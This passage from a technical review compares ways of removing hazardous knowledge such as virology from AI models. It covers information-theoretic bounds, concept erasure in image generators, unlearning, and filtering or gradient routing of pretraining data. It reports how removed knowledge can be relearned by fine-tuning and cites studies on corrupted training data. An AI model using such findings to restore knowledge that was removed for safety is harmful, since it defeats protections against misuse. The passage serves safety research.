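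Even without dependence between replies, the simple sum can slightly understate the total leakage. The proof relies on a quantity that is never negative for mutual information but can be negative when only impermissible answers count. Suppose the answer is yes or no, both equally likely, and only "yes" is impermissible. If the truth is yes, each reply independently has a 50% chance of including a certain detail, and if the truth is no, the detail never appears. One reply then leaks 0.1038 bits and two leak 0.2098 bits, slightly more than double. A developer can restore the guarantee by applying the limit to ordinary mutual information, which is never smaller than the measure that counts only impermissible answers.

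### The price of randomised refusal

To show that a mechanism can meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues describe a randomised response. The model gives its normal reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The probability is

t = ε / (largest leakage that any reply could cause)

or 1 if that is smaller. If a reply could leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.5 bits, t is ¼. The model answers a quarter of the time, and the average leakage is ¼ × 2 = 0.5 bits. This limits only the average, since one observer in four still receives the full 2 bits. If the developer wants the same 0.5 bits to cover ten replies, each reply gets a limit of 0.05 bits and the model answers one time in forty.

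Because t is set by the worst case, it applies to harmless questions too. A benign user gets a reply only a quarter of the time, so the model keeps a quarter of its usefulness. But much of this loss occurs because the mechanism is crude. In the earlier example with a 2-bit secret and 8 bits of unrelated knowledge, randomised response would give a user 2.5 of the 10 bits on average. A mechanism that always released the 8 unrelated bits, and released the secret a quarter of the time, would give an average of 8.5 bits with the same leakage.

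Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every information censorship mechanism. Let S be the answer to a malicious question and Y the model's reply, with U as before. Then for every malicious question and every set of starting beliefs in the collection,

I(U;Y) ≤ ε + H(U|S) + (information that Y gives about permissible answers to the malicious question)

This limit is adapted from the work of Zamani and colleagues and closely resembles the benign-loss inequality, which comes from I(U;Y) ≤ ε + H(U|S). Both contain H(U|S) and the allowance ε, but here ε covers only leakage towards impermissible answers. The last term is new, and it raises the limit because a reply may now reveal any amount of information about permissible answers. If every answer is impermissible, that term is zero and the two limits are the same.

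In terms of loss, the result is

benign knowledge lost ≥ I(U;S) − ε − (information about permissible answers)

With an overlap of 1.5 bits and an allowance of 0.5 bits, the earlier inequality implies a loss of at least 1 bit. If the reply also gives 0.3 bits about permissible answers, the minimum falls to 0.7 bits. The bound applies to one malicious question at a time, so it can understate the loss when a developer has to protect thousands of answers together.

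Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defenses will inevitably reduce usefulness for benign users. Their inequality supports this only where the overlap is larger than the other two terms. In those cases, better engineering can't remove the limit, because it comes from the knowledge itself.

### Overlap inside an image generator

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, look for an unavoidable loss of usefulness inside a trained network. They study diffusion models that turn written prompts into pictures, and examine how erasing the concept of a horse affects a model's pictures of donkeys. After the erasure, some models still draw a horse when the prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack. Others rarely draw horses but also draw donkeys badly.

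At a chosen layer of the network, every prompt produces a point in a space of activations. A concept's region is the set of points from prompts whose pictures contain that concept, and Wang and colleagues thicken each region by a small radius. The overlap κ is then

κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of the target's region)

κ is 0 when no other concept overlaps the target's region and 1 when other concepts cover all of it. No one can compute these volumes directly, so the team sampled 50 prompts per concept and counted how many of the target's points lay close to a point from a related concept. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open model, the estimates of κ were 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

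Let ε now be a probability, the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept. Let the preservation error be the average distance by which erasure moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. The theorem is

preservation error ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L comes from an assumption of smoothness. If the activations for a prompt move by a distance d, the chance that the picture contains the concept changes by at most L·d. Erasure has to lower this chance from 1 to ε, so it has to move the activations of every target prompt by at least (1 − ε)/L. Wang and colleagues also list such a minimum displacement as a separate assumption. Prompts about other concepts move too if their activations lie in the overlap. If they make up at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts, the theorem follows.

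To test smoothness, Wang and colleagues compared prompts that differed by a synonym, a scene or an object. They estimated L as 0.174, the largest change they found in the chance of showing the concept per unit of distance. But the largest change in a finite set of comparisons doesn't establish a limit for all prompts. The comparisons also used only the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the erased one.

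With L at 0.174 and ε at 0.05, erasure should move target activations by at least 5.5. Six methods that erased the concept of horses moved them by about 6 to 16, which fits the second assumption. Erasure also affected related prompts more than unrelated ones. A method called TRUST moved activations by 15.8 for prompts about horses, 8.8 for similar animals and 3.1 for castles and cars.

The last step of the proof is weaker. κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, but the proof needs the share of prompts about other concepts that fall in the overlap. Suppose that horses occupy 1 unit of volume, all other concepts together occupy 100, and the overlap is 0.8. Then κ is 0.8, but if prompts about other concepts are evenly spread, fewer than 1% of them fall in the overlap.

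The same problem appears in the measurements. For horses, the formula requires all other concepts to move by about 4.4 on average. STEREO, a method that erased horses almost completely, moved prompts about castles and cars by only 2.1. Most things a model can draw are no more like horses than castles are, so the true average is probably below 4.4, unless L is much larger than estimated. The argument is more plausible as a claim about concepts closely related to the erased one.

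Smoothness limits how much moving activations can change a picture, but it doesn't imply that the picture must change at all, let alone get worse. The claim that pictures of donkeys must get worse therefore depends on experiments.

### What thirteen methods did

Wang and colleagues erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, with thirteen methods (SAeUron could not handle castles). An image classifier labelled the resulting pictures. In the table, "erasure" is the percentage of pictures that no longer show the target when the prompt names it. "Neighbours preserved" is the accuracy on closely related concepts, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

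| Method | Erasure | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method scored both above 90 on erasing the target and above 80 on preserving neighbouring concepts. The gentler methods also left more of the target behind than their erasure scores suggest. When prompts only hinted at the target, the model produced it 24.5% of the time after SEOT, compared with 3.5% after STEREO and 58.7% before any erasure.

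This is good evidence that the tradeoff is hard to escape, but it doesn't show how much of the damage is necessary. CPE and STEREO erased the target about equally well when prompts named it, yet CPE preserved 72% of the target's neighbours and STEREO only 18%. So most of STEREO's damage was probably avoidable. CPE's 28% loss may be avoidable too, since it is only the best result so far at that level of erasure.

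More overlap was associated with more damage. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours of castles, where κ was lowest, and 2% of the neighbours of dogs, where it was highest. It moved neighbouring activations 3.4 times as much for dogs as for castles, while κ was 3.3 times as high. But four of the five targets were animals with similar values of κ, so the trend depended heavily on castles. Wang and colleagues then tested four methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Across these targets, κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but the average share of neighbours preserved fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Overlap seems to matter, but it explains little of the total damage in this second group.

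### What carries over to language models

The theorem doesn't easily extend to hazardous knowledge. A classifier can check whether a picture contains a horse, but there is no comparable test for hazardous knowledge, because a model may supply the premises from which a dangerous fact follows without ever stating the fact. Wang and colleagues tested only everyday objects and note that harmful content remains untested.

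κ also belongs to one trained model, and even to the place where researchers measure it. The estimate for castles ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across the layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and it was 0.72 in a later model, SDXL. The ranking of concepts was more stable, and Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking. The theorem's limit therefore comes from model-level entanglement and doesn't have the permanence of the privacy bounds.

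Damage does concentrate near the target in language models. *GONE* (2026) compares the retained facts whose internal representations were most and least similar to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the probability of correct answers differed by about 10% between the two groups and was lower for the more similar facts. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports that a model's outputs changed more on retained examples closer to the forget set. Wybitul and colleagues found better tradeoffs in less entangled models when they kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

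Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain part of this pattern in a simple setting. They take a linear model, represent each example as a list of numbers x and unlearn one example by training the model to get it wrong. The extra error on a retained example is approximately proportional to

(x_retained · x_forgotten)²

The dot product measures the overlap between the two examples, or how strongly they point the same way. An overlap of 0.8 causes sixteen times as much extra error as an overlap of 0.2.

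But this error is measured against a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten example, so retraining avoids it by definition. Dolgova and Stich also reduced the damage in image classifiers by replacing random training labels with the predictions of a small model trained on similar retained examples. So a better method can avoid some of the damage that closeness to the forget set predicts.

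A stricter result concerns multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) separates knowledge that a model gained in its main training from knowledge added later by fine-tuning. A developer can remove the later knowledge with no loss of usefulness by restoring the earlier weights. Under assumptions about the original model, the paper proves that forgetting knowledge from the main training must lower performance on other knowledge. This is again a limit on changing a trained model, and it doesn't rule out an equally good model that never saw the material.

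### When a single update must do harm

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers the still narrower question of whether one small training step can increase forgetting without harming retained performance. The answer depends on two gradients. The forget gradient g_f is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the error on the forget set fastest, and the retain gradient g_r is the same for the retain set. The developer wants to raise the error on the forget set but not on the retain set. Chen and colleagues measure the conflict between these aims by the dot product of the two gradients. They call it κ, but this report calls it the alignment a to avoid confusion with the overlap of regions in image models, which is unrelated.

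Suppose that the step can have length at most R and has to raise the forget error by at least Q. To a first approximation, harm to the retain set is unavoidable exactly when

a > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

The condition is easier to understand through the angle θ between the gradients. The most forgetting that a step of length R can achieve is R‖g_f‖, so let q be the fraction of this maximum that the developer demands. For angles below 90 degrees, harm is unavoidable exactly when

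sin θ < q

A step that leaves the retain error unchanged has to be perpendicular to the retain gradient. The best such step follows the perpendicular part of the forget gradient, whose length is sin θ times that of the full forget gradient, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Without increasing the retain error, the developer can get 87% of the maximum forgetting at 60 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees, and 17% at 10 degrees. If the gradients point in the same direction, any forgetting increases the retain error. At 90 degrees or more, the two aims don't conflict.

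Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a small image classifier by making the forget set more and more like the retain set. Alignment rose almost in proportion to the similarity, and both aims became harder to satisfy together with every method they tried. When the forget set was a random sample of the training images, even their own algorithm, which chooses the least harmful step, reduced performance on the retain set. Alignment also increased as unlearning went on, so harmless steps that are available at the start can run out.

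The same team then tested Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on a set of questions and answers made for unlearning research. The average alignment was 0.0006 when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set, and 0.0004 when it didn't. Both values are tiny compared with the maximum of 1 that applies when gradients are shortened to a length of 1, as the team usually did. In both cases their algorithm increased forgetting and improved retained performance at the same time. This test gives little support to the view that forgetting must usually do harm, although it used far milder material than virology.

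The condition applies to one small step from one set of weights. It doesn't rule out a different sequence of steps that avoids the damage, or a later step that repairs it. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly proves that when gradients conflict strongly along a single direction of change within a layer's weights, any improvement in one aim worsens the other. A developer may still be able to make progress along other directions.

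A step that passes the test can also do harm, because the retain error is an average over the whole retain set. The average can fall while performance gets worse on the few examples closest to the forget set, much as Yi-34B's average score did not show its loss of virology.

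## The view that careful training can keep the loss small

The unavoidable loss under perfect erasure, I(U;S), can't be larger than the secret, and the secret may be a small part of its subject. Suppose a model has a million bits of benign knowledge about biology and a thousand bits of hazardous knowledge. The unavoidable loss is then at most a thousand bits, or 0.1% of the benign knowledge. The guarantee proved by Zamani and colleagues implies that a mechanism with access to both U and S never has to lose more than those thousand bits.

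On this view, most of the damage in experiments like the one on Yi-34B comes from removing the knowledge too late. A trained network stores dangerous and harmless material in the same parameters, and nothing marks which parameters hold which. Before training, the material is in separate documents and sentences, which the developer can label. Labels help for much the same reason that an eraser with access to the secret can preserve more than one with access only to the benign data. The comparison is loose because labels identify dangerous passages but not the dangerous knowledge a reader could infer from safe ones.

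A filter that keeps every benign document preserves usefulness but still leaks at least I(U;S) bits, the information that the useful content U shares with the hazardous content S. If hazardous knowledge is a small part of what the model knows, this leakage is tiny compared with the whole, but it could still include all of the hazardous knowledge. Training-time methods should work best where dangerous facts are hard to deduce from harmless ones. Experiments can't measure I(U;S) directly, but they can show how much a model still learns about a subject left out of its training, and what else it loses.

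### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model, and versions without documents related to biological threats for others.

Both filters started from a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from the biology papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. About 92% of documents in the main training text contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The stronger filter discarded all the flagged documents, removing 8.4% of the main text and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used in the last phase of training. The weaker filter treated the main text the same way, but in the last phase a classifier checked the flagged documents again and discarded only 5.0% of that phase's text. Filtering used less than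 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The team found that someone could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran 1,076 questions in a form where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored at chance in this form. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained network's activations on dangerous text.

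Filtering had minor effects on general ability, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no net loss outside biology. They tested retained biology with high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP, so the test couldn't detect a fall in virology like Yi-34B's. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens on the subject, more than ten times as much as models treated with methods applied after training.

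The main objection to this kind of filter is that it discards a lot of good text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents only at a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. If the same held for everything the stronger filter discarded, it removed nearly 5% of all the training documents unnecessarily, and most of these were probably about biology or medicine.

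Even a filter that catches 98% of dangerous documents may not be enough. If a dangerous fact appears in 100 documents and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The developer can catch more by discarding more harmless text, but this tradeoff comes from the classifier's errors rather than from I(U;S), and a perfect classifier would remove it. O'Brien and colleagues likewise regard these errors as a solvable engineering problem rather than an inherent limit. They chose to filter too much rather than too little, and they warn that discarding so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

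Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a weakness for models with public weights, but a possible advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only, so that a vaccine researcher, for example, could still use some of the knowledge the filter removed.

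### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data much more finely, at the level of individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because models this small are too weak to show dangerous capabilities.

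Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training text. In the milder version of their method, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces them.

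Filtering individual tokens loses less biology than filtering whole documents because most documents mix medical and non-medical text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A 1,000-token article on cell biology, for example, might include 100 tokens on treating an infection. A document filter must either keep the whole article, including the medical passage, or discard it along with 900 tokens of biology. A token filter can remove the medical passage and keep the rest.

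Rathi and Radford confirmed this with models of 521 million parameters, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two kinds of filter left models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered models were better at predicting biology text.

For their largest models, they report a measure called compute slowdown. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. This error falls more and more slowly as training compute grows, so a gap in error is hard to interpret. Rathi and Radford convert it into compute. They take the error on medical text of a filtered model trained with compute C, find the compute C* at which an ordinary model reaches the same error, and calculate

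compute slowdown = C / C*

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000 with the stricter token filter and about 30 with the document filter. An ordinary model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size, so the token-filtered model would need to increase its compute by an even larger factor to match an ordinary model of its own size.

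The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. When developers scale models efficiently, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so 1/7,000 of the compute corresponds to a model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the estimate seems to extrapolate the ordinary models' curve below the tested range. The comparison with 30 also doesn't hold the loss in biology constant, although the experiment with 521-million-parameter models does. Still, 7,000 is so far above 30 that token filtering almost certainly removed much more.

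Other tests gave similar results. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. When the models wrote their own answers to ordinary people's health questions, token filtering cut correctness by a factor of ten or more. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance in biology declined slightly, and performance outside biology and medicine did not noticeably change.

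These models also provide evidence on the worry that a model can't refuse dangerous requests it doesn't recognise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model with the stricter token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the ordinary model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material to do this. The filtered models were much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would have more trouble training them to answer some medical questions and refuse others.

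Medicine may be too easy to separate to serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It has a large vocabulary of its own, and Rathi and Radford could choose where to draw the boundary. They put virology, immunology and human physiology on the medical side, so a model that lost all three still counted as keeping its biology. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to divide virology itself, where dangerous and harmless passages use many of the same words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. They also note that their classifier detects knowledge of a subject, while some text may improve a dangerous capability without mentioning the subject. They still consider filtering the safer choice while methods applied after training remain so easy to undo. In their largest models, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after the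 stricter token filtering as after RMU.

### When some labels are wrong

Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more tokens and training larger models on what was left, but this also reduced performance on everything else.

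Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a form of gradient routing, to tolerate such errors. Training normally alternates between a forward pass, in which the network predicts each next token in a text, and a backward pass, in which the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter and uses it to reduce the prediction error. Selective gradient masking reserves a few parameters in every layer for the subject to be removed, and alters either the forward or the backward pass, depending on the label.

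| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the subject | Normal | Gradients of unreserved parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
| Uncertain | Normal | Normal | All |
| Clearly about something else | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |

The text in the last row trains the network to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer permanently sets these parameters to zero, which removes the knowledge stored in them. An earlier version of gradient routing blocked the backward signal at a layer's activations, which distorted the updates to other parameters and still let the unwanted text change some of them. The newer method calculates every gradient normally and then discards the unneeded ones.

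Mislabelled text does less damage here than with a filter. If the classifier mistakenly puts a biology article in the uncertain group, the article still mostly changes the reserved parameters, because the network has already learned from other articles to handle biology there. This effect is called absorption.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering with the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The percentage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

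The explanation is less certain than the result. Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did, but the two languages changed the unreserved parameters by similar amounts. The size of the updates therefore can't fully explain why so little knowledge of Spanish ended up in the unreserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

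They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. For comparison, a weak filter discarded only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is the percentage of its training compute that an ordinary model could give up and still match the altered one. A negative penalty means the altered model did better than the ordinary one.

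| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A 95% penalty is equivalent to a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a 99% penalty to a 100-fold slowdown. Masking had a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%). The penalty is larger when masking is compared with the filtered models, which improved on general knowledge because they trained on more general text in place of the discarded data.

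Masking compares well with the strict filter, because it removed more biology and did a little over half as much damage to the neighbouring subjects. It compares less well with the weak filter, because raising the slowdown on biology from 20 to 100 increased the penalty on neighbouring subjects from 7% to 38%. Shilov and colleagues concede that the weak filter's result might make filtering seem practical here, but they argue that frontier models learn from so few examples that the articles a filter misses could matter much more. They also compared the methods at different points in training and found that, for any given performance on the neighbouring subjects, masking left the model with the least knowledge of biology.

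The weak filter caused a 7% penalty even though it left the articles on medicine and chemistry in place. The model got worse at these subjects because its training data lacked the biology articles. Shilov and colleagues expect a stronger effect from a perfect filter, which would also remove the biology inside other articles. This supports the view that the subjects overlap, though a 7% penalty is fairly small.

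Relearning biology took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking. In a second experiment, removing military history and warfare instead gave similar tradeoffs between removal and retention.

### Removable modules for several subjects

If a subject is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others, the developer may not want to remove it for everyone. With filtering, each combination of subjects requires a separate training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, obtain many combinations from one run with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer of the network has a large core that is always on and one small module per subject:

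layer output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology runs through the core and the virology module, always updating the module but only sometimes updating the core. General text always updates the core, and it sometimes runs with a random module on so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for approved researchers.

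Roland and colleagues measure performance by the compute ratio, C*/C, which is the inverse of the compute slowdown. Ideally it would be at least 1 for everything kept and 0 for everything removed. In a small test on children's stories, they varied the probability that a topic's text updated the core. As the probability rose from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 for general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics with their module on. But it also rose for removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89. Sharing more of the network improved performance on what the model kept but made removal less complete. The test shows a tradeoff within GRAM, and another method might do better.

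The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject supplied 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text, and the update probability was one half. Averaged over five combinations of subjects, GRAM performed about as well as separately filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, with a fifth of the total training compute. With its module on, virology reached a ratio of about 0.98. The modules worked when switched on together, so four of them allow 16 combinations. Low-rank adapters, small additions trained after the core is finished, matched GRAM when used one at a time but generally did worse in combination. After further training on about half a million tokens, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than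 an unlearning method.

GRAM was clearly better than filtering at removing knowledge when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, so the filtered model had lost little knowledge of them. For general text, the ratio was 0.99 with filtering and 0.96 with GRAM. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's better removal to absorption, as Shilov and colleagues do, but say this explanation still needs direct investigation.

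A ratio of 0.60 is a slowdown of 1.7, far smaller than 7,000. Much of the difference probably comes from what the teams measured. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test articles, while Roland and colleagues averaged over whole papers, which consist largely of ordinary words that any model can predict. In single sentences, they found the extra error concentrated in a few specialist terms. The subjects they removed were also tiny parts of the training text, so the ordinary model had learned little about them. Slowdowns from different experiments therefore can't be ranked against each other.

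As with medicine, the choice of subjects may have made the test too easy. Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code, looks unlike most other programming languages, and papers on nuclear physics are easy to tell from web pages. Roland and colleagues partly guarded against this by including general scientific papers in the core text, so that the modules couldn't specialise merely in the format of a paper. They also accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when dangerous and desirable capabilities overlap substantially.

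The experiments on medicine, Wikipedia and GRAM also differ from the theoretical argument in how much they removed. In theory, the loss is small when hazardous knowledge is a thin slice of a subject, but these experiments removed whole subjects. Everything harmless in virology or medicine counted as part of the target, so losing it counted as success. Removing a thinner slice might do less damage, but only if a classifier could separate that slice from the rest of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to trying this, and their stronger filter discarded a twelfth of the main training documents.

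### From small models to frontier models

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so it matters how the results change with size. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training text in proportion. With both filtering and GRAM, the gap between the altered and ordinary models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the subjects kept. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, available in any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material, which a filtered model has no chance to learn.

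The evidence is thinner for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology when its module was on. They attribute this to a change in how they combined updates during training, and believe that with the right settings its performance would have matched filtering. The relearning test also used the same half a million tokens at every model size. Larger models were trained on more text, so these tokens were a smaller share of it, and some of the larger models' greater resistance to relearning was to be expected.

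The trend could also reverse. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

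Labelling may also get harder for developers at the frontier. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models much more capable than the ones they were training, but a frontier developer has no more capable model to label its data. They partly address this problem by showing that a token classifier trained on a weak model's labels became more accurate than the labels themselves, although document classifiers did not.

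Roland and colleagues expect that implementing GRAM in a commercial model would take considerable engineering effort. They have not tested whether the separation between modules survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Frontier developers are in the best position to measure the loss of usefulness at full scale. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most of them use basic data filtering for safety. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which filtering documents proved highly effective against knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had disclosed by August 2025 about filtering their own models' training data. They found no precise account of what the companies had removed, how much they had removed or how they had judged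 the result. Outsiders could not tell from those disclosures how much usefulness the models had lost through filtering.

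## The view that mutual information is the wrong measure

By the benign-loss inequality, a release that leaks at most ε bits about the secret S loses at least I(U;S) − ε bits of the benign knowledge U. Critics accept the proof but doubt that mutual information captures what a developer needs to prevent. It does not account for the effort needed to work out a secret, it applies only to random quantities, and it weights all bits equally.

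### Secrets that are too hard to work out

Suppose the benign knowledge U is a number N, the product of two random primes of 1,024 binary digits each, and the secret S is the smaller prime. N determines S, so I(U;S) is the full entropy of S, about 1,000 bits. By the inequality, perfect erasure must therefore lose about half of the roughly 2,000 bits in N. But hiding half of N would not improve safety in practice, because nobody has publicly shown how to factor such numbers with existing computers, and websites already publish them as encryption keys.

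Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix this by limiting the observer. They choose a set V of predictors that the observer could run, such as neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor examines the release Y, assigns probabilities to the possible secrets and receives the usual logarithmic penalty for giving the true one a low probability. Then

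usable information about S in Y = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Y)

where H_V(S|Y) is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in V achieves with access to Y, and H_V(S) is the smallest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. Compute slowdown, the measure from the filtering experiments, is similar in spirit because it expresses lost knowledge as effort.

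The benign-loss inequality fails for usable information. Suppose the secret is now whether the smaller factor of N leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. N determines the answer, so I(U;S) is 1 bit, but no fast way of guessing it from N is publicly known. A developer who publishes N therefore loses no benign knowledge and leaks almost nothing usable about the secret, whereas the inequality would imply a benign loss of about 1 bit.

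The proof fails at the chain rule, which allows the information in two variables to be counted in either order. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order matters to an observer with limited computing power. Its example is a one-way permutation, which scrambles strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Predicting the input and then the output takes about n bits in total, because the output is easy to compute from the input. Predicting the output first also takes about n bits, but the input remains partly unpredictable afterward, so the total is higher. If one-way permutations exist, as cryptographers generally assume, the gap between the two totals exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows.

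The data-processing inequality, another standard rule, also fails for usable information. It implies that no calculation on a message can increase the information it carries about anything else. But Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message makes its contents more usable. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess and learned strategies that fill megabytes of weights. *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously describes the effect as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

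Mutual information can understate a leak as well as overstate it. Suppose an outsider already has N, the product of two large primes, and a chatbot tells them the smaller prime. Because N determines that prime, the conditional mutual information I(S;Y|N) between the secret prime S and the chatbot's output Y is zero, so by this measure the chatbot has leaked nothing. Similarly, a chatbot could help an attacker by working out a dangerous conclusion from textbook facts, without the measure counting it as a leak.

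Defenders of mutual information can reply that factoring is an extreme case. Cryptographers chose it because it is hard, and there is little reason to expect that deriving the dangerous facts of biology from the harmless ones is nearly as hard. Attackers may also find better methods while published weights remain in circulation.

Xu and colleagues showed the danger of assuming a particular kind of attacker. On three datasets, they trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural network. The representations mostly hid it from that class, but other classes could still extract it. A developer who limits only usable information has to guess correctly which methods attackers will use, a guess that achieving low mutual information makes unnecessary.

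### Choosing what is random

A trained model's weights are fixed, and so are the facts of virology. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) explain in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that Shannon's measures can break down when applied to fixed quantities. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) prove in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the mutual information between a deterministic network's input and its hidden layers is vacuous. To measure the information in weights, Achille and colleagues choose one probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data and another after seeing it. They compare the arbitrary choice of these distributions to choosing a unit of measurement.

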